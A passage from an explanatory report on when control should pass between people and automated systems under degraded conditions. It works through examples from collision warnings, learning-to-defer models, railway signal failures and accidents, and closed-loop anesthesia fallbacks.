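- If fog makes unsafe episodes five times as common but also raises the false-detection rate from 2% to 10%, the two changes cancel out and the break-even point stays at about one-seventieth.

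The 70% response rate may also be too high. In this example the computer would issue about 2,072 warnings, of which 94, or one in 22, would be genuine. Drivers who heard that many false alarms might stop responding. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information before judging the situation, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic brakes need less time than a person does, so the delay is less of a problem for them.

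Whether the errors are independent matters little when the computer is good at both judgements. If it makes one kind of error 5% of the time and the other 1% of the time, it gets both judgements right in 94% to 95% of cases, however the errors are related. But suppose a dirty camera or thick fog lowers its probability of getting each judgement right to 0.6. If the errors are independent, the probability of getting both right is 0.36, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2, if the errors never coincide, to 0.6, if they always do. Automatic braking would still prevent at least as many accidents as the warning, but the size of the gain would be unknown.

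Weather that affects the computer can also affect the driver's response. Suppose half of the unsafe episodes happen in clear weather and half in fog. In clear weather, the computer detects 99% of the episodes and drivers respond to 90% of warnings. In fog, the figures are 91% and 50%. The averages are still 95% and 70%.

| Accidents prevented | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 88% | 98% |
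| Fog | 45% | 90% |

On average, automatic braking prevents 27 percentage points more of these accidents, but the gain is 10 points in clear weather and 45 in fog. A designer who used the average would overstate the case for automatic braking in clear weather and understate it in fog. Before choosing automatic braking for fog, the designer would also have to count false detections there.

### When an attempt to take over can fail

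An inattentive driver may not respond to a warning, and an operator may fail to take control from a machine that is performing badly. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model called Flip-Team, in which a person and an autonomous system pursue the same goal. Only one of them has control at a time, and the model penalizes each transfer.

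The main result is easiest to see with single numbers. Suppose the autonomous system has control. Let *D* be the advantage of human control, meaning the future cost if the system continues minus the future cost if the person takes over. An attempt to take over costs *h*, in attention and effort, whether or not it works, and it succeeds with probability *p*. The attempt is therefore worth *pD* on average and costs *h*, so it pays when

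*D* > *h* ÷ *p*.

With a switching cost of 0.3 and a 70% chance that a takeover succeeds, the person should try to take over once human control is better by about 0.43. If the chance of success falls to 30%, the advantage has to reach 1.0. A tired person who is less likely to succeed may therefore be right to leave a mediocre machine in control for longer, even if they would do better than the machine after taking over.

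The system can also request a handoff. In the model, this adds a penalty *a* for the system, but the transfer is then certain to succeed. Requesting a handoff is better than leaving things as they are when the advantage *D* is greater than *h* + *a*, which is 0.5 if *a* is 0.2. An operator with a 30% chance of success would need an advantage of 1.0 to justify a solo attempt, so it is much better for the system to make the request. Banik and Hovakimyan derive *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*), here 0.6, as the chance of success below which a solo attempt is never the best option.

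The model's most generous assumption is that the operator always takes over when the system asks. Real operators sometimes do not, and even willing ones need time. The model also lets control pass from the person to the system only when both agree, so it does not cover automatic emergency braking.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated quadrotor that could move only up and down and had to reach a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. A second computer controller stood in for the human. It corrected errors faster but at a higher running cost. The researchers set the probability of a successful override by hand, at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end, and gave Flip-Team these values. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

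| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| "Human" throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Autonomous system throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than when the simulated human stayed in control and 11% lower than when the autonomous system did. The strategy in the last row gave control to the simulated human whenever the aircraft was too far from its target state, and took it back when the error shrank. This is close to the intuitive rule of calling a person when the machine does badly, but its cost was higher than that of never switching. It switched about half as often as Flip-Team, so its poor result must have come from worse timing rather than the number of switches.

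The test supports the reasoning about costs but offers no evidence about how operators behave. Using the rule in practice would require an estimate of *p*. The paper proposes counting how often the person has overridden the system, out of all the moments when the system had control and did not ask for help. But an alert operator who rarely overrides a reliable machine would get the same low score as one who has stopped paying attention.

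### Passing on the right cases

The conditions discussed so far worsen for a whole task at once, but conditions can also vary from one case to the next. A model that reads medical scans might handle most of them and hand a few to a doctor. The obvious approach is to hand over the scans the model is uncertain about. In *learning to defer*, engineers instead train the model to hand over the cases that a person would judge better than the model would.

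The training data must show what people decided on the same cases, as well as the right answers. For each case *x*, the model learns to give an answer or to defer. If all errors are equally harmful and asking a person costs *c*, the best policy is to defer when

P(person is wrong on *x*) + *c* < P(model is wrong on *x*).

This is the general handoff rule applied one case at a time. Unlike a simple uncertainty trigger, it includes a term for the person's errors. An invented set of 1,000 scans shows why that term matters.

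| Type of scan | Number | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 2% | 4% |
| Blurred | 100 | 30% | 40% |
| Showing a surgical implant | 100 | 20% | 5% |

The model alone would make 66 errors, and the doctor alone would make 77. If the doctor has time for 100 scans, an uncertainty trigger would send the blurred ones, because the model is wrong about those most often. Blurred scans are also the hardest for the doctor, who does even worse on them than the model, so the total would rise from 66 to 76 errors. A model that had learned to defer would instead send the scans with implants, and the total would fall from 66 to 51.

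Degraded conditions cause problems for this method because they tend to be rare, so the training data may contain few examples of them. The data may also record decisions that rested doctors made in a quiet week, even though the model will be deferring to tired doctors during an epidemic. If the model defers many more cases than usual, the doctor has less time for each, and the error rates that the model learned no longer hold. Engineers could limit the number of deferred cases or retrain the model on recent decisions, but the model would still need a way to detect changes in the doctors' performance.

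### Sharing control instead of switching it

Switching gives all the control to one party, even when the two are almost equally good. Shared control can instead give each of them a part. In *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), Wang, Na and colleagues describe a common way of combining a driver's steering with a computer's:

steering applied = λ × driver's steering + (1 − λ) × computer's steering.

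The weight λ ranges from 0, where the computer has full control, to 1, where the driver does. Designers can let λ change with conditions. Some cars combine the two inputs electronically. In others, the driver and the computer turn the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel how the computer is steering.

Huang and colleagues adjust how much of the steering the driver and the automation each do when the automation gets worse, for example because of a faulty steering actuator. Their system predicts the car's path half a second ahead and rates the risk by how close the car would come to other vehicles and the edge of its safe area. As the risk rises, the system lowers the limit on the automation's contribution, so the driver has to do more of the steering. They report that this compensated effectively for the degraded automation in their tests. They still recommend an immediate handover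 to the driver when the automation fails completely, as in a loss of power, because it can then no longer contribute.

How much sharing control helps depends on how close the two parties are in accuracy. Suppose each would steer a car with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 centimetres from the ideal line, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. An equal mix of their steering reduces the typical error to about 7 centimetres. If fog raises the driver's typical error to 40 centimetres and leaves the computer's at 10, an equal mix gives about 21 centimetres, roughly twice the computer's error alone. The best mix gives the driver only 6% of the weight and achieves 9.7 centimetres, barely better than switching entirely to the computer. Mixing helps even less if the same gust or worn lane marking causes both parties to err.

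Averaging can also be dangerous when there are two good answers. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and the driver steers left while the computer steers equally hard to the right, an equal mix drives the car into the obstacle, even though either party alone would have avoided it.

A gentler form of sharing leaves the final decision with the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car approaching from behind. Under "hard protection", the car briefly stops responding to the driver's steering, while "soft protection" stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver push through. Hard protection prevents the collision whenever the computer correctly detects both the lane change and the danger. Soft protection also requires the driver to give up the manoeuvre, so its chance of success, like that of a warning, depends on the driver's response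 as well. However, it lets the driver complete a safe lane change if the computer is wrong. Such errors are more likely here than with braking, because the computer has to infer the driver's intention early, for instance from glances in the mirror.

Shared control avoids an abrupt transfer, but Banik and Hovakimyan object that when a system blends two inputs, the person has to supply one at every moment. That is tiring over a long task and makes it hard for one person to look after several machines. Continuous sharing would be impossible for the operator with 20 delivery robots.

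Pairing a person with a better machine does not guarantee a better result, even when the person has time to think. Brodeur and colleagues cite an older experiment on six difficult diagnostic cases, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 but kept control of the diagnosis scored 76%, only two points higher than physicians with only conventional resources.

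## When stopping is safe: failed signals and slippery rails

Choosing between a person and a machine is less urgent when the task can wait, as it usually can once a train has stopped. When a signal fails, the equipment therefore stops the trains before anyone has diagnosed the fault. People then keep trains moving at low speed, a practice called *degraded working*, until technicians have repaired the equipment.

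This order largely avoids the clash between urgency and difficulty, because stopping the trains is urgent but simple enough for a machine. People should then have time to think about the difficult task of moving the trains without working signals. Several of the accidents below happened because people did not take that time.

### How equipment fails towards red

Many railways detect trains with *track circuits*. Equipment at one end of a section of track feeds a small electric current into the rails, and a relay at the other end detects it. As long as the current arrives, the section counts as empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay releases and the signal guarding the section stays red. A broken wire or a power cut also stops the current. Because the circuit cannot distinguish these faults from a train, its designers made them keep the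 signal red too.

A second device, the *interlocking*, keeps a signal red unless the route beyond it is safe. The points (the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another) must be in the right position, and no conflicting route may be open.

*Command, controlling and signalling*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), explains that stopping trains controls the immediate risk but causes delay, so most railways have procedures for moving them while the equipment is still broken. The line is often clear. Rail Technical Strategy's *Degraded Mode Working System (DMWS)* (2020) notes that some routes closed by a failure are safe to use, but staff lack the information to confirm which.

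### One train past a failed signal

Suppose a track circuit fails at a British junction with a level crossing just beyond it. The signal turns red, and the driver of the next train stops and radios the signaller. Before the train can go on, people have to take over five checks that the equipment normally makes.

| Check | Normal working | Degraded working |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the line ahead empty? | Track circuits detect any train | The signaller works it out from the display and by talking to drivers |
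| 2. Are the points in the right position? | The interlocking keeps the signal red if they are not | The signaller checks the indicators, or someone goes to the site to inspect and secure the points |
| 3. Is the level crossing closed to road traffic? | The interlocking keeps the signal red until it is | The signaller has to remember to lower the barriers, or to ask an attendant to do it |
| 4. May the train go? | The signal changes to green | The signaller gives spoken authority to pass the red signal, and the driver repeats it back |
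| 5. Can the train stop in time? | Signals give advance warning, and automatic protection can brake the train | The driver goes slowly enough to stop short of anything visible on the line |

Normal working resumes at the next signal that still functions. Until then, as ORR puts it, "there are few engineering controls to rely on", and safety depends on following the procedure and communicating well. ORR concludes that railways should avoid degraded working as far as possible. It recommends remote monitoring of equipment so technicians can repair parts before they fail.

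Several human checks in a row are a weak substitute, as a rough calculation shows. According to *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), people perform typical signalling tasks correctly more than 99% of the time, but outside factors can make errors many times more likely. If each of the five checks goes wrong once in 200 times, independently of the others, at least one goes wrong in about 2.5% of movements. If pressure makes each error ten times as likely, the figure rises to about 23%. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the line ahead is usually clear.

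### Two near misses

RAIB describes a case in which the third check failed. In August 2015, an equipment fault in Lincolnshire meant that an attendant had to work South Drove level crossing by hand. The fault also kept a signal red at Tinsley's crossing, two miles before South Drove, although Tinsley's itself still worked. The signaller told the attendant to lower the barriers at South Drove. He then authorised a passenger train to pass the red signal and warned its driver about South Drove, but he did not lower the barriers at Tinsley's or mention that crossing to the driver. The train went over Tinsley's before the barriers were fully down. The red road lights had just started to flash, and a car had stopped for them.

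The signaller had concentrated on the broken crossing and forgotten the working one. He had not used the route cards, which list what to check on each route and are meant to prevent such mistakes.

In the other case, the signalling equipment was working. In December 2017, a freight train broke down near Heaton Norris Junction, outside Stockport. It was clear of the main lines but still inside the signalling section, so the signaller could not clear the signals for two passenger trains approaching side by side. Under growing pressure, he gave both drivers spoken authority to pass the red signals. But the points were still set from an earlier movement and directed one train across the path of the other. One driver noticed and stopped, but the other saw the points too late and crossed at 30 mph, narrowly missing the first train.

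Both trains had human permission to make a movement that the interlocking would have blocked. Driving on sight worked for only one of the two drivers.

RAIB looked for common causes in 39 investigation reports and 298 other logged incidents, and interviewed signallers at four sites. It identified five: workload, changes to equipment or procedures without enough input from signallers, weak management of competence, reliance on experience that formal training did not cover, and problems in local management. The incidents happened during both normal and degraded working. RAIB did not count the movements that went well, so its data cannot show how much more dangerous degraded working is.

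The study explains why signallers may perform worst when they have to take work back from the equipment. Excess workload harms decisions and communication, particularly after a quiet period, and an equipment failure can cause such a sudden increase. Automatic route setting lets one signaller handle far more trains in normal conditions, but creates extra work when the signaller has to override it. The signaller may also have less information than usual. When an attendant takes over a level crossing, for example, the signaller has more conversations to handle but may lose the camera view and the alarm for approaching trains.

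Blaming the signaller does little to fix this. Of 19 industry reports that RAIB reviewed, 15 attributed the incident to a slip or lapse, and all 19 recommended more training, monitoring or development for the individual. Only eight also recommended changes to factors such as equipment or staffing.

### The Shanghai collision of 2011

On 27 September 2011, construction work at a station on Shanghai's Line 10, one of the city's newest subway lines, cut the power to the signalling system. Wu (2011), in *Negligence cited in subway accident*, reports the official findings that automatic train control stopped working and staff began to direct trains by telephone. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the trains were running more slowly than usual.

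About 40 minutes after the power failed, one train had stopped as instructed in the tunnel between Laoximen and Yuyuan stations, and a second train was instructed to proceed towards it. The second driver saw the stationary train and braked, but hit it at 35 km/h. The collision injured 295 people and killed nobody.

Investigators found that the dispatcher broke regulations by giving the orders without knowing exactly where the trains were. Station staff should have been a second check, but they also broke the rules by accepting the orders. Investigators also blamed faulty installation of the backup power supply. The authorities punished 12 people, including the chairman and president of the company that ran the line.

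Chinese rules issued in 2019, quoted in the Beijing municipal investigation team's *Report on the 14 December Rear-End Collision on the Changping Line* (2024), show what a safer restart would involve. Before using telephone working, staff must confirm that every train in the area has stopped, know where each one is and prepare the route. They may then let only one train at a time into the section between two stations, and its driver must carry a written authority. The first train may not exceed 25 km/h. Confirming the trains' positions would have revealed the stationary train in Shanghai. The speed limit would have helped too, because a train at 35 km/h has about twice the kinetic energy of one at 25.

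A written authority does not help if it is the wrong one. In June 2024, after automatic signals failed in West Bengal, a goods train ran into the back of the Kanchanjunga Express and killed ten people, including the goods train's driver. The Tribune reported that he held a paper authority to pass the defective signals. According to Asianet Newsable, the official investigation found that staff had issued the wrong form, which did not specify a speed. The Ministry of Railways stated in *CRS Report on Collission of Kanchenjunga Express with Goods Train* (2024) that the Indian government has since issued a single set of rules and forms for such failures.

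Staff can also skip degraded working altogether. A Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) case study describes a subway train whose automatic control failed in March 2010. The brakes came on automatically just after the train left a station, and the control centre told the driver to switch the protection off and continue. Nobody introduced another way of keeping trains apart to replace it. At the end of the line, the driver found another train on the track ahead and stopped about 60 metres short of it.

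### A technical backup for failed signals

Since people are a weak fallback, Britain's railway has tried to develop a technical one, the *Degraded Mode Working System*. As the trade magazine Rail Engineer described it in 2020, extra trackside equipment would monitor the points independently, disconnect them from the normal interlocking and stop anything from moving them. Each train would report its position by satellite through its cab radio.

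After a failure, the signaller would select the affected zone and check on a screen that the points were in the right position. The system would then send an electronic authority to the cab, naming the signals where the movement starts and ends. The driver and signaller would still confirm it by voice. As the train moved, the cab screen would count down the distance left, and an alarm would warn both the driver and the signaller if the train went too far. The first train would cross points at no more than 15 mph, and later trains could reach 50 mph.

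Rail Engineer explained in an earlier article that staff may currently have to travel to the site to secure the points or act as hand signallers while trains queue. Setting up degraded working typically takes three hours, which the developers hoped to cut to 15 to 20 minutes. Rail Technical Strategy put the possible saving at up to 25% of the annual cost of signalling failures on equipped routes.

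The system would not fully replace the human fallback, because the signaller and driver would still make every decision. The system would give them better information for the second check and supervise the limit of the movement. It would not monitor level crossings and could not have detected the mistake at Tinsley's. The designers dropped an early plan to let it move points that were in the wrong position, because that would have required a higher standard of reliability, which was unaffordable.

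A quicker restart could also encourage railways to run more trains in degraded conditions. If the system halved the risk of each movement but tripled the number of movements, the total risk would rise by half.

Progress has been slow. The project began in 2011 under another name. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, planned a night-time trial with test trains in Somerset and Wiltshire for late 2022. A later page by the rail safety body RSSB, *Degraded Mode Working System Sub-group*, still lists completing an operational trial as the next task. In its current guidance, ORR welcomes the development of technical help for degraded working but mentions no system in service.

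### Slippery rails

Stopping protects a train only if it has enough room to stop. Rain, snow and fallen leaves reduce *adhesion*, the grip between wheel and rail, so some automatic lines return control to a person in these conditions.

In the July 2025 version of its guidance, *Command, Control and Signalling*, ORR explains that automatic driving is typically set to brake harder and later than usual so that more trains fit on the line. This leaves less room for error when the rails are slippery. A driver who knows about the conditions can brake earlier and more gently. ORR wants the industry to find ways for automatic driving to allow for changes in adhesion.

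Beijing's Changping Line followed this practice. Its trains normally drove themselves, but drivers took over in snow. The signalling system still displayed a recommended speed, sounded an alarm if the driver exceeded it, and applied the emergency brakes at a higher threshold. If the wheels slipped so much that a train lost track of its position, the system also stopped it. The driver then had to continue at no more than 25 km/h until the train had passed two location beacons in a row.

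On the snowy evening of 14 December 2023, that happened to one train. The controllers stopped a second train behind it and held a third at Xi'erqi station. The lead controller had a colleague release the third train 26 seconds after the hold took effect, although the second was still standing on the line. Nobody told the third train's driver about the stopped train, and he accelerated to about 95 km/h, close to the speed the system recommended.

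| Distance to the stopped train | What happened |
|---|---|
| 695 m | The recommended speed began to fall and an alarm sounded, but the driver did not brake |
| 586 m | A second alarm sounded because the train was above the recommended speed |
| 524 m | The driver braked |
| 519 m | The system applied the emergency brakes at 93 km/h |
| 0 m | The trains collided at 49 km/h |

The collision left 130 people with fractures, according to Caixin's *Snow and Human Error Caused Beijing Subway Collision, Investigation Finds* (2024). On dry rails, the train would have needed about 401 metres to stop, so the emergency brakes would have prevented the accident. In the snow, it needed about 820 metres. Even if the driver had braked at the first alarm, he would probably have hit the stopped train, though more slowly.

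The official report blames both the controllers and the driver, but the handoff had also achieved little, because the driver moved the controls while the speed advice still came from a system that made no allowance for snow. Its manufacturer had said that the system did not protect against bad weather and that the operator needed its own rules. The operator had told drivers to keep a good lookout and slow down when appropriate, but not to what speed. Between five o'clock and the collision, 12 of the 35 trains on that stretch had slipped, and the operator had taken no specific action.

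A lower speed would have helped more than a change of driver. At the braking rate the investigators measured, a train travelling at 93 km/h needs about 730 metres to stop once the brakes take hold, while one at 25 km/h needs about 53 metres. The same reduction in speed would help an automatic system, provided someone told it to slow down or it could detect the slipping itself.

Beijing has since moved towards returning control to the automatic system in bad weather. The Beijing Work Safety Committee Office's *Evaluation of Corrective Measures after the 14 December Collision*, which began in August 2025, reports that the operator had upgraded the line's signalling with a "wet rail" mode designed to let trains drive themselves in rain and snow. The evaluators urged the operator to bring it into service faster. The operator had also set speed limits for 20 slippery stretches across its network,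 added control-room alarms for slipping trains on five lines and built 300 metres of shelter over the track.

The right direction for passing control on slippery rails can change when engineers improve the automation. A driver is the better choice while the automatic system brakes as if the rails were dry and the driver knows they are wet. Once the system can measure the grip and adjust its braking, it may do better than a driver who has to judge the grip by eye at night.

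### When the equipment misses its own failure

Track circuits are safe only if a fault makes the track appear occupied. Safety+Health's *NTSB determines probable cause of 2009 fatal transit collision* reports that a failed track-circuit module in Washington instead caused the automatic control system to stop detecting a stationary Metro train. Another train struck it from behind near Fort Totten station on 22 June 2009, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010). The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

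Railway engineers call this a *wrong-side failure*, because the equipment fails towards "clear" instead of "danger". Such failures are rare, but when one happens, the first step of the railway's response is missing: no signal turns red, so nothing triggers a handoff.

After the collision, Metro had operators drive trains by hand and did not return its whole network to automatic driving until 2025. Manual driving involves the operator more actively in watching the track, but it does not fix faulty train detection. If the operator follows speed instructions from the same control system, an undetected train ahead makes those instructions wrong too. Fatal collisions are also too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show much about which way of driving is safer.

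Better detection deals with the problem more directly. ORR notes that in many British signal boxes, a signaller notices that a track circuit has missed a train only if they are looking at the right part of the display at the right moment. Newer systems can raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected order, such as when a train vanishes from one section without appearing in the next. That alert can trigger a stop.

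### How long a stop stays safe

These cases show that a safe state has to meet three conditions. The system must be able to reach it from its current state, which the Beijing train could not do in 519 metres of snowy track. Once there, the system must need little or no active control. A parked train meets this condition, but a patient under anesthesia never does. The rest of the system must also allow for the safe state, since the stopped trains in Shanghai and Beijing were safe only as long as nobody sent another train towards them.

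Waiting also gets more dangerous over time. A train without power in a tunnel can become hot and dark, and passengers may need medical help or try to walk out along the track. After the Beijing collision, some passengers broke windows and climbed down onto the line, and staff took more than three hours to finish evacuating about 2,400 people. RAIB describes a similar problem at level crossings where drivers telephone for permission to cross. Refusing permission is safest if a train might be near, but a driver who waits too long may cross anyway.

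The decision to restart can therefore rest on a comparison of expected losses. Suppose moving a stranded train to the next station under degraded working has an expected loss of 1. Waiting adds 0.005 a minute for the first hour and 0.05 a minute after that, as the carriages heat up. A 40-minute wait for repairs adds 0.2, so the train should stay where it is, but a three-hour wait adds 0.3 + 6 = 6.3, so the train should move.

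The need to bring stranded trains to platforms does not justify running a normal service. Moving ten stranded trains requires ten risky movements. Sending six more trains an hour past the failed signals for three hours would add 18 more, mainly to reduce delays. The case for degraded working is much weaker once passengers can leave the trains.

Staff may find it hard to separate those two reasons for restarting. The signaller at Heaton Norris felt pressure to get traffic moving, and the Beijing investigators found that the subway operator's routine assessments focused on punctuality. A fixed procedure could protect staff from some of that pressure by requiring them to locate every train before releasing any. The 2025 evaluation found that the operator's revised rules still did not clearly require this when service resumed.

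Delays still do harm, and the harm grows with the size of the area that stops. Rail Engineer reports that one signalling failure between Cheadle Hulme and Crewe closed the line for three days. Britain is also moving much of its signalling into twelve large control centres, and ORR warns that a fire, cyberattack or power cut at one of them could affect a wide area. A stop that is safe for each train can strand thousands of people, just as robotaxis that all stop together can block a city's streets. ORR therefore expects the centres to have backup equipment and contingency plans, so that one fault does not stop everything they control.

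## When the process cannot be stopped: anesthesia

A patient under general anesthesia cannot wait for help the way a stopped train usually can. The body keeps clearing the drugs, losing blood and reacting to the surgery, whoever controls the drug pumps. Switching off an automatic pump and leaving it at its last rate are therefore both treatment decisions. If the pump is switched off, the drug level falls and the patient begins to wake.

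### How a computer controls anesthesia

General anesthesia often combines three drugs. Propofol keeps the patient unconscious, remifentanil suppresses the response to pain, and rocuronium relaxes the muscles. Rocuronium also stops the patient from breathing unaided, so a ventilator takes over.

*Closed-loop anesthesia* is drug delivery that a computer adjusts from measurements of the patient. It works as a repeating cycle:

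1. Electrodes on the forehead pick up electrical activity from the brain, and a monitor turns it into a depth reading. A common one, the *bispectral index* (BIS), runs from 100 in a fully awake person down to 0 when the monitor detects no brain activity.
2. A controller compares the reading with a target range, often 40 to 60.
3. The controller works out a new dose, and the pump changes its rate.
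4. The patient responds after a delay, the reading changes, and the cycle starts again.

An anesthesiologist supervises and can override the controller.

Controllers choose the dose in different ways. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020) tested a controller in Brussels that treats changes in BIS as a response to pain. After a small change it adjusts only the remifentanil, and after a larger one it adjusts both remifentanil and propofol. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) tested AsisTIVA, a Japanese system that fits a curve to each patient. As the patient falls asleep, AsisTIVA records how far BIS drops as the propofol concentration rises, and uses this to estimate the concentration that would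 hold BIS at 45.

### A failing sensor or a failing patient

The cycle depends on the depth reading, which can rise because the patient is waking or because something has corrupted the signal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, lists movement and interference from electric cautery among the things that can distort a depth sensor's reading (*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, 2023).

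The two explanations call for control to pass in opposite directions. If the patient is waking, the controller should keep control, or take it from a clinician who is busy elsewhere, because it can raise the dose within seconds. If the sensor has failed, the controller will raise the dose of a patient who was already deeply enough asleep, so control should pass to the anesthesiologist, who can judge depth from blood pressure, heart rate, sweating and what the surgeon is doing.

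A railway track circuit has a similar ambiguity because a broken wire looks the same as a train, but a red signal is safe in both cases. An anesthesia controller has no drug rate that is safe under both explanations.

Sometimes the reading is correct, but the controller cannot treat the cause. A fall in BIS can mean too much propofol or too little blood reaching the brain. The controller will cut the propofol in both cases, but that won't stop a haemorrhage. If a drug line comes loose, BIS rises and the controller pumps faster, but the drug never reaches the patient. A person has to take over in both situations, but a trigger that checks only signal quality would miss them because the sensor is still working.

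### When the reading jumps from 50 to 75

Suppose the depth reading jumps from 50 to 75 in the middle of an operation. The controller has five options.

| Controller's action | If the patient is waking | If the sensor has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the dose | Treats the problem at once | Gives too much drug, which can lower blood pressure dangerously |
| Hold the last rate | The patient goes on waking, perhaps aware but unable to move | Does little harm while the patient's needs stay the same |
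| Move to a preset rate | Helps only if the preset rate is high enough for this patient | Gives some patients too much and others too little |
| Stop the drug | Makes the patient wake sooner | Wakes a patient who was properly asleep |
| Sound an alarm and hand over | Delays treatment until the anesthesiologist reacts | Lets the anesthesiologist find the fault and use other signs |

The last option, an alarm, has to come with one of the other four actions, because the pump still has to run at some rate, or stop, while the anesthesiologist works out what is wrong.

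Once the drug is stopped, the patient stays unconscious for a few minutes at most. In the AsisTIVA trial, patients whose drugs the system had controlled woke an average of 9.4 minutes after the propofol stopped, and some woke much sooner. Those patients were at the end of surgery, and a patient still being operated on could wake faster.

The choice between raising the dose and holding it depends on how likely the reading is to be true and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that holding the rate while the patient is waking does 10 units of harm, and that raising it on a false reading does 4. If *p* is the probability that the patient is waking, raising the dose is better when

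10*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 29%.

The controller should then raise the dose even if the reading is twice as likely to be false as true. But in a frail patient whose blood pressure might collapse, raising the dose on a false reading might do 30 units of harm. The controller should then raise the dose only if the reading is more than 75% likely to be true, so with the same reading it should hold the rate.

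A second measurement can help more than a better rule. Suppose half of such jumps are real, and the heart rate also rises in 80% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. If the heart rate rises, the probability that the patient is waking rises to 89%, high enough to justify raising the dose even for the frail patient. If the heart rate stays level, the probability drops to 18%, low enough to justify keeping the dose unchanged for both patients.

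Heart rate, the second measurement, can also be misleading. A third of the patients in the Brussels trial took beta blockers, which limit how much the heart rate can rise, so a steady heart rate in those patients is weaker evidence that the depth sensor is wrong.

### Two systems with opposite fallbacks

SEDASYS was a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and upper endoscopies. It gave propofol in lower doses than surgery requires, so patients kept breathing on their own. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), it measured oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing and blood pressure. It also checked whether the patient squeezed a handset in response to a sound or vibration. The doctor's team set the dose, and the machine intervened when the patient seemed too deeply sedated.

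| What SEDASYS detected | What it did with the propofol |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation falling to 92%, or breathing slowing | Paused it, then restarted at a lower rate once the alarm cleared |
| More serious loss of oxygen, or breathing that had stopped | Stopped it until a clinician restarted it |
| Low blood pressure or an abnormal heart rate | Sounded an alarm and left the dose alone |

It also increased the patient's oxygen supply as saturation fell, to as much as 12 litres a minute.

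The FDA explains why low blood pressure did not make the machine stop the drug. Low oxygen and halted breathing are closely linked to over-sedation, but low blood pressure may come from a fainting reflex, for which a lower dose may be the wrong treatment. A physician had to make that diagnosis. Stopping the propofol by mistake also did fairly little harm. If an oxygen probe had only slipped off a finger, the patient might become uncomfortable but would still be breathing and able to complain.

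AsisTIVA does the opposite. When the BIS signal becomes unreliable, it gradually raises the target concentration of propofol. It also never lets the target fall below a fixed minimum, which is lower for patients aged 80 or over. Its patients cannot move, so with too little propofol they could be awake and unable to show it. If they get too much, the ventilator keeps them breathing.

This fallback can give patients more propofol than they need. One patient in the trial spent long periods more deeply anesthetised than the target range because the propofol was already at its minimum. Patients with severe disease might tolerate the extra propofol badly, and only two of the 60 patients assigned to AsisTIVA had severe disease.

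The American Society of Anesthesiologists told FDA that SEDASYS could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. Stopping propofol does not reopen a blocked airway, so someone in the room would still need to know how to do that. FDA at first rejected the machine, then approved it in 2013.

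The manufacturer withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. Adoption had been slow, and the system had reached only a handful of facilities, according to *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, an article from AORN, a US association of operating-room nurses. In February 2016, the FDA had approved changes to how the software handled false oxygen readings and poor signals, according to beudamed's copy of the FDA record, *P080009 S011*. Slow adoption is a commercial reason for withdrawal, so it does not settle whether stopping the drug automatically was the right fallback.

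### What FDA asks of manufacturers

FDA does not prescribe one fallback for every device, because the safe choice depends on the patients and the place of use. Its September 2023 guidance makes recommendations that manufacturers may depart from. FDA has since added a notice about quality-management rules that took effect in February 2026, but the recommendations are unchanged.

FDA gives the example of a device that responds to a disconnected sensor by alerting the clinician and continuing the drug at a predetermined level. This corresponds to the preset rate in the table above, combined with an alarm. The fallback must not interfere with a clinician who wants to take over, and the design should allow for the time the clinician needs to react.

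FDA also asks for a proper exchange of information. When the device hands over, it should display:

- why it changed mode and how to fix the problem
- how much drug it has given
- the recent history of the patient's vital signs.

When the clinician returns control, the device should prompt them to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise its dose limits would not account for drugs the clinician injected by hand, and the next dose could be too large.

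Alarms should sound before the controller runs out of options, for example when the pump has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected without bringing the reading to the target. That alarm would catch the loose drug line, which a check of signal quality would miss.

A controller that works well can also hide a problem. Suppose a controller keeps a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug while the patient bleeds internally. The blood-pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. An anesthesiologist adjusting the pump by hand would notice having to keep raising the dose. The FDA therefore wants devices to display current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. The dose can be a better trigger for a handoff than the measurement the controller is holding steady.

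If the manufacturer relies on a clinician to spot danger and step in, FDA asks for test results showing that users can do so. It also recommends that devices log mode changes and clinician interventions.

### Trials against manual control

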